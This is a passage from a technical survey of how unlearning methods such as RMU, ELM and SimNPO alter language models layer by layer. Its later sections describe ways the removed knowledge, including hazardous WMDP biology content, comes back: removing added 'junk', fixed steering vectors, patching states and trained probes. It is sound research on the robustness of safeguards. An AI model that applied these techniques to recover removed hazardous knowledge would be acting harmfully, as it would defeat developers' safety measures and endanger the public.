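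To see what had changed inside the models, they subtracted the average hidden state on neutral prompts from the average on pressured prompts, which gave a direction that represents the pressure. At layer 8, this direction was much the same before and after unlearning, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 in QwQ and 0.95 in the DeepSeek model. At layer 56, the average position of the pressured-prompt states along the original direction went from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in the DeepSeek model.

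These numbers are consistent with a change in the late layers, but they come from two different measurements, so they don't establish how the change varies across layers. A direction can stay the same at layer 8 while the states move along it. Tang and Khanna also found that a probe could still distinguish pressured from neutral prompts with 93% to 99% accuracy after unlearning, but the two kinds of prompt contain different words, which makes them easy to distinguish. An honest answer still requires the fact, so there was little reason for this training to change the layers that retrieve it.

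Results for code models are more mixed. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) covers the unlearning of deprecated programming interfaces in StarCoder2, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. Where hidden states changed, they changed mostly in the later layers. But under gradient difference, DPO and NPO, CKA stayed close to 1 in all three models, meaning the hidden states barely changed at any layer. SimNPO changed them more, and a method labelled RLFT changed them most. Under RLFT, CKA declined steadily from the middle layers onward in StarCoder2, whereas in the other two models the change was concentrated in the final layers.

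CKA can miss the loss of a single fact, so DPO or NPO may have removed knowledge even where CKA is near 1. *PrivUn* (2026) nevertheless uses CKA profiles to study the unlearning of private data. It links changes near the output to forgetting that fails against an active attacker, because the private information persists in the hidden layers.

### Does late movement mean that late weights changed?

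If training altered every block slightly and in a consistent direction, the changes would add up in the hidden state, and the difference from the original model would grow with depth even if no block had changed more than another. A late block can also turn a small difference in its input into a large difference in its output, even if its own weights haven't changed. Steady accumulation would explain a gradual decline more easily than the sharp drops that Xiang and colleagues and Balaji and colleagues report, but those drops don't rule out an amplified early change.

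The choice of token can also affect which layers appear to change. Xiang and colleagues measured the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, as did Tang and Khanna. In the experiments by Geva and colleagues, the answer reached that token only in the later stages of recall. If unlearning damaged what the early MLPs add at an author's name, the end of the prompt might look almost normal until the layer at which the missing fact should have arrived. Measuring the hidden states at the author's name as well would help distinguish this case from one in which unlearning actually changed the later layers.

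Balaji and colleagues also measured the weights, which avoids both problems. They trained only LoRA matrices, $A$ and $B$, added to the language model's attention projections. The size of the weight change at a layer is then

$$\Delta W_\ell = \lVert B_\ell A_\ell\rVert_F \cdot \frac{\alpha}{r}$$

summed over the trained parts of that layer, where $\alpha/r$ is a fixed scaling factor. Layers 24 to 31 received disproportionately large updates in all three models. Unlearning from text and unlearning from images also gave similar profiles, with correlations between 0.55 in LLaVA and 0.71 in IDEFICS. This is fairly direct evidence that late weights changed most. It does not show that those changes had the most effect, since a large change in a weight can matter less than a small one elsewhere.

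Large gradients in a layer also don't necessarily mean that training that layer alone is enough. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports large gradients in the final layers during unlearning, but training only the last two layers produced poor unlearning. The paper's method for choosing which blocks to train leaves those two layers out.

In classifiers, the change can be even closer to the output. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that methods for forgetting a whole class mainly change the weights of the final layer, while the layers below still represent the forgotten class. The corresponding part of a language model is the unembedding. Hong and colleagues compared it before and after unlearning and found a cosine similarity above 0.999, so language models do not seem to forget in quite this way. The test isn't very strict, however, because fine-tuning usually changes any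 large weight matrix by only a small fraction of its size.

### Evidence for changes in early and middle layers

The evidence for earlier changes suggests that unlearning acts on more of the network than the movement profiles imply, though it does not show early hidden states moving further than late ones.

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) measures how strongly an unlearning step affects a model's performance through the weights of different layers. Its measure, the G-effect, is the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the model's error on some set of data. A large value means that an unlearning step on those weights also changes the error a lot. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the G-effect was weaker in the later layers, so by this measure the early weights have the most influence.

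This can be true even if the early hidden states barely move, because a small change in an early block passes through many later blocks, and each can amplify it. The result is harder to reconcile with the large gradients that *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* reports in the final layers. But both may be correct, because the G-effect depends on whether the two gradients point in similar directions as well as on their size.

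The study of code models found that hidden states changed mostly in the higher layers, but Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight, changed in both lower and higher layers. RLFT again produced the largest changes, and gradient ascent and SimNPO produced noticeable ones in some models. A weight's importance can change because other weights have changed, so these results don't show where training altered the model, but they do suggest that the early layers take part in the new computation.

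Some of the most interesting evidence comes from the multilingual study itself. Xiang and colleagues scaled every hidden state to length 1 and split the change on question $i$ at layer $\ell$ into two parts:

$$\Delta_i^{(\ell)} = g^{(\ell)} + \varepsilon_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $g$ is the average shift over all questions about the forgotten authors, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the rest of the shift for question $i$. The total distance grew sharply near the output. This follows from the fall in cosine there, since the squared distance between vectors of length 1 is $2 - 2\cos$. But for most languages the average shift had about the same length at every layer.

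Unlearning moved the whole group of questions together in the early layers, and the late layers mostly added changes specific to each question. A small but consistent shift like this barely changes the cosine similarity. For Chinese, the average shift was also much larger at about layers 8 to 18, almost exactly the middle third of the model. When Xiang and colleagues plotted the states for Chinese questions, the fine-tuned and unlearned versions formed separate clusters as early as layer 10.

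Their experiments on transfer between languages also cast doubt on the idea that unlearning changes only late layers. A model fine-tuned in Turkish scored only 11 out of 100 when asked about the authors in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score from 99 to 44. If unlearning acted only on late layers that turn a concept into words of one language, unlearning in English should have had little effect on Turkish answers.

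Xiang and colleagues suggest at one point that the English training disrupts representations that the languages share, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that this shared space stays largely intact. The two claims would be consistent if unlearning created a general refusal signal that works in any language. One of their experiments gives some support for this. They used English questions about other authors to compute the average shift, then subtracted it from the unlearned model's states in the middle and later layers. This restored more than half of the lost performance on English questions and some of it in the other languages.

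DPO can also spread its effect over many layers. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, summarize a 2024 study by Andrew Lee, Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues in which DPO made a model less toxic through small offsets distributed across the network. Together, these offsets kept the hidden states away from the regions that activate toxic value vectors in the later MLPs. Measuring only the last layers would have shown the difference there, but not its causes in earlier layers.

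The experiments that Atil and colleagues ran themselves are sometimes relevant to this question but do not concern an output-level loss. They trained a probe for toxicity at each of nine layers, three early, three middle and three late. They then minimized

$$\sum_{i} \left(h_i \cdot w_i\right)^2$$

on toxic text, where $h_i$ is the hidden state of the last token at layer $i$ and $w_i$ is the direction the probe had learned there. The loss pushes each state to be at right angles to the toxicity direction. They plotted it for each layer during training, so the curves show how well the model met the objective at that layer, not how far its states moved.

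The loss curves differed a good deal among four models of similar size. In Mistral-7B, the loss fell fairly consistently at all layers. In Llama3.1-8B, it rose in the earlier layers and fell in the middle and late ones. In Olmo3-7B, it rose sharply in the late layers and fell elsewhere, and in Qwen2.5-7B it exceeded 80 in some late layers. Late layers generally started with the highest loss and changed the most. Even a single objective applied at chosen layers had such different results, so a profile of how much each layer moves in Qwen2.5-7B may not hold for Llama or Mistral.

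### Restoring the original parts

We cannot tell which changes stop the model from answering by measuring how much each layer changes. In October 2024, Hong and colleagues tried to find out by putting parts of the original model back into the unlearned one. They chose ten well-known concepts each for LLaMA2-7B-chat (including Harry Potter and Star Wars) and OLMo-7B (including the Olympic Games and diabetes). They unlearned the concepts with DPO and with a form of gradient difference that also penalizes changes in the output on other text. The training passages came from RedPajama, a public replica of LLaMA's training data, and Dolma, OLMo's training data.

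Hong and colleagues considered three ways such training could make a model seem to forget. It could change the MLP coefficients, so that the model no longer activates the right value vectors; the value vectors, so that they no longer contain the knowledge; or what the attention parts extract and pass on. They restored each of these to its original state, usually five consecutive layers at a time, and measured how far the output moved back toward the original model's.

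Their measure is the Knowledge Recovery Score (KRS). If $L$ stands for the logits of the original model, $L^{*}$ for those of the unlearned model and $L^{*o}$ for those of the unlearned model after the restoration, then

$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(L^{*o}, L)}{\text{MSE}(L^{*}, L)}$$

MSE is the mean squared error, averaged over ten questions per concept and the next 30 tokens the model generates. A score of 1 means that the restoration recovered the original logits exactly, and 0 means that it brought the model's logits no closer to them. A score of 0.8 means that the squared error fell by 80%. The typical error in a logit is then about 45% of what it was, because the square root of 0.2 is about 0.45.

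Restoring one part can change others. For example, restoring the original attention output in layer 20 gives the MLPs from that layer onward a different input, so they compute different coefficients. Hong and colleagues therefore reran each experiment while holding the other parts at their unlearned values in the current and later layers.

| Part restored | KRS when other parts can respond | KRS when other parts stay fixed |
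|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 at every layer | very small at every layer |
| Attention outputs | above 0.3 in middle and late layers | up to about 0.08 in LLaMA and 0.2 in OLMo |
| MLP coefficients | 0.8 or more for the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more in the last three layers |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at the peak | – |

Most of the benefit of restoring attention disappeared when the coefficients could not change in response, so restoring attention had worked largely by changing the coefficients in the final MLPs. Hong and colleagues conclude that these late coefficients account for most of the effect of unlearning.

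That conclusion is correct in the sense that the effect passes through the late coefficients, and resetting them removes most of it. But coefficients depend on the incoming hidden state, so those in layer 30 reflect changes in every earlier block. Restoring them cancels the consequences of all those changes, and few later blocks remain that could reverse this. A late window would therefore score well even if training had altered the early weights and left the late ones unchanged.

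The results for earlier windows narrow this down somewhat. The score began to rise from about layer 15 for attention and about layer 20 for coefficients. Restoring the coefficients in a short stretch of early blocks did not bring back much of the output, as it should have if the MLPs in that stretch had done most of the damage. This leaves either a late edit or one spread over many layers, which a window of five layers could only partly repair.

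KRS is also a rough measure of knowledge. It gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary, so a few words such as "Hogwarts" and "Hermione" have almost no influence on it. Adding the same constant to every logit would change the error without changing any probability, because such a shift doesn't affect the softmax output. Unlearning also changes much more than the target concept. In a separate experiment with four output-level methods, Hong and colleagues measured how much the wording of the models' answers overlapped before and after unlearning. As training continued, answers about the concept and answers to unrelated questions both drifted from the originals.

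Some of the recovery in KRS may therefore come from the model returning to its ordinary way of answering, rather than from regaining facts about Harry Potter. Computing the score on the unrelated questions would show how much of the recovery this explains. Counting how many answers became correct again after each restoration would also help.

### Do the value vectors still hold the knowledge?

Hong and colleagues infer from these experiments that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors essentially unchanged. The most obvious support is that restoring the original value vectors had almost no effect, but that result is weak evidence by itself.

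Suppose a block has only two value vectors, one that raises the score of "Hogwarts" and one that raises the score of "Sorry". On some question, the original model gives them coefficients of 5 and 0, and the unlearned model gives them 0 and 5. Even if unlearning had also erased the "Hogwarts" vector, restoring it would have no effect, because the model would multiply it by zero. The experiment therefore gives the same result whether unlearning erased the vector or left it unchanged.

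Restoring the coefficients is a better test. Multiplying the "Hogwarts" vector by its old coefficient of 5 would bring "Hogwarts" back only if the vector had survived. This restoration produced scores of 0.8 or more with the unlearned model's own value vectors in place, so those vectors must still do most of what they did before, at least in the last few layers. Restoring coefficients and attention together scored above 0.9, so changed value vectors can explain little of the squared error. KRS has the same weakness here, though, because it averages over the whole vocabulary, and damage to a handful of concept-specific vectors might barely change that average.

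The donor objection, that activations from the original model may contain the answer, also applies to the restored coefficients. LLaMA2-7B has about 11,000 coefficients per token in each block, and they determine how much of each value vector is added. By the last three blocks, the original model has probably determined most of its output, so the restored coefficients might already encode the answer, and the unlearned model's value vectors might only convert it into words.

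How serious it is for a value vector to survive unlearning depends on which words' scores it raises. Almost any language model would contain a vector that raises the score of "Apple", so its survival is no evidence that the model still stores the fact that Apple owns Beats Music. The survival of a vector that raises "Hogwarts", "Hermione" and "Dumbledore" together is more serious, because a model that was never trained on text about Harry Potter would be unlikely to contain one.

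The ConceptVectors benchmark, from which Hong and colleagues took their concepts, concerns vectors of this more specific type. Hong, Yu and colleagues introduced it earlier in 2024, in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. They multiplied value vectors by the unembedding to see which words each one promotes, and found vectors in LLaMA and OLMo that correspond to particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods changed these vectors very little and mostly suppressed their use. Damaging the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to manipulate the models into revealing it.

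This evidence avoids both problems with the restoration experiments. Comparing the weights before and after unlearning does not depend on whether the model still selects the value vectors, and it uses no activations from another model. The damage experiment also shows that the original models used the vectors. Atil and colleagues report that in the 2024 study of toxicity, the value vectors that promote toxic language also largely remained after DPO. The main limitation is that ConceptVectors includes only concepts for which a value vector is easy to read through the unembedding. Knowledge spread over many vectors, or held in attention weights, might respond differently to unlearning.

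It is also unclear how much a surviving vector contributes to a specific answer. TOFU would allow a cleaner test, with the retrained model as the control. Its full and retrained models start from the same pretrained model, so their value vectors should roughly correspond. One could copy the full model's late coefficients into both the unlearned and the retrained model and compare how often each then gives the correct answer. Restoring the value vectors as well would show whether unlearning had damaged them.

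## What happens when the edit is made in early or middle layers?

Unlearning with RMU changes the weights in a few early blocks and leaves all the later blocks unchanged. The later blocks still produce nonsense on the forgotten subject because the hidden states they receive are badly distorted. When researchers repair the distortion, most of the forgotten answers come back, although a linear probe can read very little of them from the model's hidden states before the repair.

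### How RMU distorts the hidden states

Most of the evidence concerns one model, a version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released after using RMU on hazardous biology and computer security. In their tests, RMU lowered Zephyr's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, but only from 58.1% to 57.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Training pulls the states after block 7 toward the random target by changing only the value vectors in the MLPs of blocks 5, 6 and 7. The keys stay the same, so a key that responded to virology before unlearning can still respond to it, but its value vector may now push the hidden state toward the target. Hong and colleagues inferred nearly the opposite about output-level losses, which seem to leave the value vectors intact.

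The states on hazardous text also become much longer. In Yi-34B, Li and colleagues found that the length of these states rose sharply after about 200 training steps, while states on harmless biology and computing texts kept roughly their usual length. Their experiments suggest that later layers process such long vectors poorly.

A likely reason is that each block rescales its input to a standard length before using it. Suppose the state on a virology question is its normal content plus a random vector five times as long, at right angles to it. After rescaling, the normal content is only about a fifth of the size it would be without the random vector, so the block responds mostly to the random vector.

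Later blocks also do little to remove the random vector, because each one adds to the hidden state and none was trained to cancel that vector. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) measured the length of the hidden state vectors on forgotten subjects at every layer of Zephyr. In the RMU version, the length remained abnormal through all the later layers.

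### What should the model say if RMU works perfectly?

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, worked out what the later layers would do if RMU fully reached its goal. The state of every hazardous token at the target layer would then be $cu + \varepsilon$, where $cu$ is the random target and $\varepsilon$ a small error. Write $g$ for everything the later blocks do, $J$ for the derivative of $g$ at $cu$, and $W$ for the unembedding. For a small error, the logits are approximately

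$$W g(cu + \varepsilon) \approx W g(cu) + W J \varepsilon$$

The first term is the same for every question. If $\varepsilon$ is random noise, the second term contains no information about the question either, so the model can only guess. *Forget What Comes Next* illustrates this with questions about the occupations of a person's two parents. If both questions lead to the same state, the model must either give the same occupation for both or not answer.

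Dang and colleagues expected such a model to be less confident in its words. They had Zephyr generate 30 tokens for each of 3,260 WMDP questions, before and after RMU, and recorded the highest logit at each step. After RMU, these logits were generally lower and covered a narrower range, as predicted.

The same analysis also explains why RMU resists automated attacks that search for a string of odd words to add to a prompt. These attacks use the gradient of the output to choose the next change in wording. If the state at block 7 hardly depends on the wording, the gradient is close to zero and gives no useful guidance. This protects a model whose users control only the prompt, but it is much weaker protection against someone who can change the hidden states.

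The derivation's weak point is its assumption that $\varepsilon$ is noise. If $\varepsilon$ still depends on the question, the later layers could use the information it carries. Dang and colleagues found that with a large enough $c$, most states on hazardous text had a cosine similarity to $u$ of nearly 1. But even a cosine of 0.99 leaves a component at right angles to $u$ that is about 14% as long as the whole state, and a component that size can carry plenty of information about the question.

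### Removing the "junk"

An informal analysis of the released Zephyr model in 2024 showed that much information survives. The researchers compared the hidden states of the original and unlearned models at the last token of hazardous prompts. The states differed dramatically from the output of block 7 onward, and their length also jumped there. On this account, RMU adds a lot of "junk" to the hidden states when the subject is hazardous and otherwise does almost nothing.

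When the researchers removed the junk, the model mostly wrote coherent text again. It regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on the biology questions and about 45% of what it had lost on computer security. Some of its answers were fluent but wrong. For instance, its answer to a question about drug resistance in influenza was that no relevant mutation was known, although the original model's answer had included one.

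The researchers took the remaining gap as a sign that RMU also does some deeper damage. They suggested that neurons which used to contribute knowledge on hazardous subjects now produce junk, so removing the junk does not restore their old contribution. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

Another possibility is that the first analysis did not remove all the junk. In a later test reported in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), a correction raised an RMU model's biology accuracy from 28.0% to 61.2%, closing about 91% of the gap to the original model's 64.5%. If a better correction recovers more, at least some of the gap in the first analysis came from an incomplete correction rather than lost knowledge.

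### How long does the random vector have to be?

The right length for the target, $c$, depends on the model and the layer. Li and colleagues set $c$ to 6.5 for Zephyr-7B but to 300 for Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. Dang and colleagues found that a larger $c$ lowered Zephyr's WMDP accuracy faster but also reduced its MMLU accuracy more.

With $c$ fixed at 6.5, RMU worked when the target layer was between 3 and 10 and failed from layer 11 onward. In the early layers, the states on hazardous text started out shorter than 6.5 and grew toward that length during training. In the middle and late layers, they were already longer than 6.5, and training barely changed their length.

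Their remedy, adaptive RMU, sets the length of the target in proportion to the state that the original model has on the same text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\ell - \beta\,\lVert h_\ell^{\text{orig}}\rVert\,u \rVert^2$$

With $\beta = 5$, adaptive RMU makes the target five times as long as the normal state at whichever layer the developer chooses. The part of the loss that protects harmless text stays the same. At layer 7 of Zephyr, adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for ordinary RMU, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.8 points more. Averaged over target layers 11 to 31, its biology accuracy was 15.6 points lower than that of ordinary RMU.

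So the vector's length explains much, but not all, of why RMU works best in early layers. When Dang and colleagues applied adaptive RMU at layer 31, biology accuracy hardly fell in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B or Yi-6B.

### A reaction to subjects, not to facts

The edited blocks seem to react to the subject of a text more than to particular facts in it. Li and colleagues found that RMU also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which they had wanted to keep. They used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set because RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set.

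Dang and colleagues made the test harder by replacing Wikitext with general biology papers and other text from GitHub as the retain set, which shares many words with the forget sets. Adaptive RMU then had almost no effect at most target layers. At layers 6 and 10, biology accuracy did fall below 30%, but MMLU also fell to about 30%, so the model had lost most of its general knowledge. This suggests that RMU does not remove individual dangerous facts, because a retain set of harmless biology should not have interfered with that so much.

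The later layers also respond to what the inserted vector represents. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one that represents truthfulness in the model. The models still did badly on WMDP but did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. This fits the idea that the later blocks of an RMU model work normally but receive a strange input.

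### Giving the later blocks their original input

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tested the later blocks directly, using the released RMU model and the original Zephyr, which they called the donor. They gave both models the same question, replaced the unlearned model's hidden states at every token of a chosen layer with the donor's, and then ran the unlearned model's remaining blocks. The rest of this section uses their numbering, which starts at 1, so the edited blocks 5, 6 and 7 become blocks 6, 7 and 8.

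On the 1,273 biology questions of WMDP, the original model scored 0.650 and the RMU model scored 0.303. The RMU model scored 0.632 when supplied with original states after block 6, and 0.658 when supplied with them after block 7.

Supplying them after block 8, the last edited block, would necessarily restore the original score exactly. The result at block 6 is more informative because the edited blocks 7 and 8 still run after the replacement. These two blocks do almost no harm when their input is normal.

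Sharma and Trivedi also swapped individual blocks between the two models. Putting a single original block back into the RMU model raised its score to 0.63 for block 6, 0.62 for block 7 and 0.47 for block 8. Putting a single RMU block into the original model did no damage, and the model still scored between 0.64 and 0.66. Its score dropped to 0.30 only when they inserted all three RMU blocks.

The edit's effect therefore depends on the three blocks acting in sequence. Perhaps block 6 shifts the activations slightly in the random direction, and blocks 7 and 8 amplify the shift. A model with only two of the three edited blocks can still answer nearly all the questions that the original could. This is evidence against the edited neurons having lost much knowledge of their own, unless all three blocks held copies of the same knowledge.

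### Did the donor supply the answers?

To check whether the donor's states already contained the answer, Sharma and Trivedi gave the donor the same question as the RMU model, but with the four options reordered so that the correct answer had a different letter. They then put the donor's states into the RMU model after block 6. The RMU model chose the letter that was correct in the donor's version 60.6% of the time, and the letter that was correct in its own version 12.6% of the time.

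The second number is below the 25% expected from guessing, as it should be if the model follows the donor. The letter from the original order is always one of the three wrong options in the donor's version. If the 39.4% of answers that were wrong were spread evenly over those options, each would get about 13%.

Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the donor's states carry the answer into the unlearned model, but their experiment doesn't quite show this. They replaced the states of all the tokens, so the later blocks had no access to the unlearned model's version of the question. Those blocks would have followed the donor's order of options whether the donor's states already contained the answer or only a readable version of the question.

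A second control helps to tell these apart. When the researchers replaced only the state at the last position, where the model makes its prediction, the RMU model scored 0.307, the same as without any replacement. Replacing the last five positions gave 0.299. So by block 6, the original model had not yet put a usable answer at the end of the prompt, and the later blocks still had to collect it from the question and the options. The states at the question and the options may already have contained relevant facts, since in Geva and colleagues' account of recall, early MLPs add associations to the words of a prompt.

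Blocks 1 to 5 are identical in the two models, so supplying original states after block 6 is the same as restoring the original block 6, and the donor can add only what that block's MLP contributes. The missing knowledge can't have been stored only in block 6, because in the block exchanges, restoring block 7 while leaving block 6 edited worked almost as well. Nearly everything needed to answer these questions must still be in the edited model's weights.

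Sharma and Trivedi also shifted the RMU model's hidden states at one layer without a donor, using a fixed vector computed from the unlearned model alone. On 891 held-out questions, the model's score rose from 0.310 to 0.489, about halfway back to the original. MMLU stayed about the same, and a random vector of the same length had no effect. A fixed vector computed by comparing the two models raised the score to 0.552. A single vector used for every question cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so even in this case the answers must have come from the unlearned model.

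### Late weights and late states

Probes on the unlearned model's own states, by contrast, detect little sign of the knowledge. Li and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of their RMU models on half of the biology and security questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did not do much better than chance at any layer. Sharma and Trivedi could read the letter of the correct answer from the original Zephyr's states with an accuracy of 0.67, but from the RMU model's states with only 0.33. Chance is 0.25, and probes they trained on shuffled answers scored between 0.23 and 0.28.

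The two results are compatible because one concerns the RMU model's weights and the other its hidden states. The late weights can still process the knowledge, but the late hidden states hold little of it in a form that a linear probe can read, because the later blocks never received an input from which they could retrieve it. Repairing the hidden states at an early layer therefore recovers most of the knowledge.

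How much knowledge appears to remain also depends on the probe. Sharma and Trivedi trained a second kind that judges each option separately as correct or incorrect. It scored 0.63 on the original model and 0.48 on the RMU model, a much smaller drop than the first probe's. To answer with a letter, a model has to compare the options and gather the result in one place, and RMU may disrupt this step more than the information about each option.

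### Which blocks change when all of them can?

In the released Zephyr model, RMU could change only three blocks. In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead let all the transformer's weights change. They computed the RMU loss at the seventh block and measured the average size of the change in each block per training step. Their main experiments use Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and the TOFU dataset of invented authors.

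They compared these changes with how much the gradients for forgetting and retaining disagreed at the start of training. A large disagreement in a block suggests that training needs to be especially selective there. The disagreement was greatest in early and middle blocks, but RMU with AdamW, the usual optimizer, changed those blocks relatively little. Because the loss is computed at the seventh block, the result mainly concerns how RMU distributes its changes among the first seven.

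Two models unlearned with the same RMU loss at the same layer can differ in how early their weights change, depending on the optimizer. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, while SOAP takes account of how the weights in a matrix vary together. SOAP made larger changes than AdamW in the early blocks, especially the first. It also moved the hidden states further on text to be forgotten, but about as far as AdamW did on other text.

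### Early edits with an output-level loss

RMU combines a loss on hidden states with an edit to early weights, so we can't tell from RMU alone which of the two produces this pattern. Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), helps separate them because it computes its loss on the output but trains only LoRA matrices in early layers.

ELM uses the original model to define what an ignorant answer would look like. The researchers put one of two descriptions in front of a text, for example that its author is an expert in bioweapons ($c_-$) or a novice ($c_+$). The target probability of the next token $x_t$ is then

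$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\eta$ sets the strength. If a word is twice as likely from the expert as from the novice, and $\eta$ is 1, its probability is halved before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Training moves the model toward these targets on hazardous text and toward its original probabilities on other text.

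In tests by Gandikota and colleagues, ELM and RMU caused similar forgetting in Zephyr, with biology scores of 29.7% and 30.5%. The ELM model's text on the forgotten subjects was more natural. A separate language model assigned it a perplexity of 10.9, compared with 24.8 for RMU and 6.0 for the original model (lower means more predictable).

ELM also gave the hidden states an unusual length in the early layers, but their length returned to normal in the middle layers. Gandikota and colleagues suspect that ELM writes more fluently because the late layers, which turn states into text, get a more ordinary input. Their linear probes still stayed near chance at all layers for ELM, as they did for RMU. A late hidden state can thus have a normal length and contain little readable knowledge of the subject, so that knowledge can be kept out of the late states without the persistent junk that RMU produces.

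Sharma and Trivedi also ran their tests on ELM and on a Zephyr model unlearned with SimNPO, an output-level method that changed the weights of the whole network. The table shows scores on the WMDP biology questions, except in two rows, which show probe accuracies.

| | Original | RMU | ELM | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks with changed weights | – | 6–8 | 5–8 | all |
| Score with no intervention | 0.650 | 0.303 | 0.242 | 0.460 |
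| Layer at which original states are supplied | – | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| Score with original states at all positions | – | 0.632 | 0.625 | 0.654 |
| Score with original state at the last position only | – | 0.307 | 0.240 | 0.475 |
| Shuffled options, scored by the donor's order | – | 0.606 | 0.625 | 0.640 |
| Shuffled options, scored by the model's own order | – | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.110 |
| Probe for the letter of the answer | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
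| Probe that judges each option | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

ELM's results are much like RMU's in most of these rows, although ELM's loss is computed on the output. This suggests that whether the late weights stay usable while the late states become nearly unreadable depends more on which layers a developer edits than on where the loss is computed.

ELM was somewhat harder to undo than RMU. Its score rose gradually as Sharma and Trivedi supplied original states at later and later layers, and they had to replace nearly all the edited blocks to restore it. A fixed correction computed from the ELM model alone raised the score from 0.241 to 0.394, closing a little over a third of the gap, compared with about half for RMU.

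### SimNPO and the middle layers

SimNPO forgot less than the other two methods, so its results are harder to compare with theirs. But they suggest that the late weights in this model are not responsible for the forgetting, even though the late hidden states move a lot.

When Sharma and Trivedi supplied the original model's states to the SimNPO model at successively later layers, its score returned to the original level between layers 11 and 13 and stayed there. More than half of the blocks still ran after that point. Training could have changed any of them, but they did not suppress the answers.

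The donor objection is more serious here than for RMU, because the original model has done much more of the computation by layer 14. Supplying only the last five positions at that layer raised the score from 0.460 to 0.521, so some of the answer had probably already reached the end of the prompt. But Sharma and Trivedi also ran the experiment in reverse, with the first blocks of the unlearned model followed by the later blocks of the original. They needed the unlearned blocks up to block 16 to reproduce the forgetting. The original model's later blocks could not recover the answers from those states, even though SimNPO had never changed those blocks. Both experiments therefore place most of the effect in the first half of the network.

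Within that half, the change is spread out. Restoring any single original block brought the SimNPO model's score to at most 0.55. Restoring four neighboring blocks brought it to 0.62, and restoring eight, starting anywhere from block 6 to block 11, brought it to between 0.62 and 0.64. Inserting eight neighboring SimNPO blocks into the original model never brought its score below 0.57. Sharma and Trivedi estimate that the change covers roughly 8 to 10 blocks.

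These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that output-level losses act through the late layers. They are compatible with the restoration experiments by Hong and colleagues if changes in much earlier blocks caused the differences in late MLP coefficients there. The studies also use different models, losses and measures, and the same SimNPO loss might act in different layers of another network.

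## At which layers can the removed knowledge still be read?

Probes can often extract answers that an unlearned model no longer gives, mostly from its middle and late layers. How much of this knowledge the model has kept is less certain, because a probe learns from the answers in its own training set and may also detect facts the model would know without the forget set. Studies that use a retrained model as a control find that some unlearning methods leave a clear trace of the removed knowledge and others leave almost none.

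### A new unembedding at every layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues took unlearned models and gave each layer an unembedding of its own. This probe starts as a copy of the unlearned model's unembedding. They then train it to predict the correct answers to forget-set questions from that layer's hidden states, without changing the model itself. For a question $q$ with answer tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the probe $W_\ell$ minimizes

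$$-\sum_t \log P_{W_\ell}\left(a_t \mid h_\ell(q, a_{<t})\right)$$

where $h_\ell(q, a_{<t})$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ once the model has read the question and the answer so far. The probe trains on 80% of the forget questions, for at most 50 passes.

On the other 20%, the probe generates the answer itself. The model processes the question up to layer $\ell$, the probe predicts a token, and that token becomes part of the input for the next step. The test at layer 10 therefore shows what the model could answer if a single trained matrix replaced all its later blocks.

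| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods | How the researchers scored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU (20 authors) | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | whether the answer implies the true one |
| MUSE-News | LLaMA2-7B | gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | word overlap with the true text or answer |
| WMDP-Bio | Zephyr-7B | gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | another language model grades the hazardous content |

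SAM is an extension of NPO that makes the forgetting more robust to small changes in the weights. SURE aims to make the forgetting persist after the model is compressed.

### What the probes recovered

On TOFU, probes on the hidden states recovered more than the model's own output gave away for almost every method.

In one MUSE-News test, the model continues a BBC article from its opening. The original model scored 56.3 for overlap with the real article, and the models unlearned with NPO, SURE and SAM scored between 0.0 and 0.3. Probes at several layers of the unlearned models still reproduced a significant part of the text. In the other test, which uses short questions about the news, probes at the final layers scored higher than the models' own answers.

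On a version of WMDP-Bio that asks for free-form answers instead of giving answer options, models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO scored almost zero on their outputs, but probes recovered substantial content from their hidden states. RMU leaked considerably more under this test than its multiple-choice results suggest.

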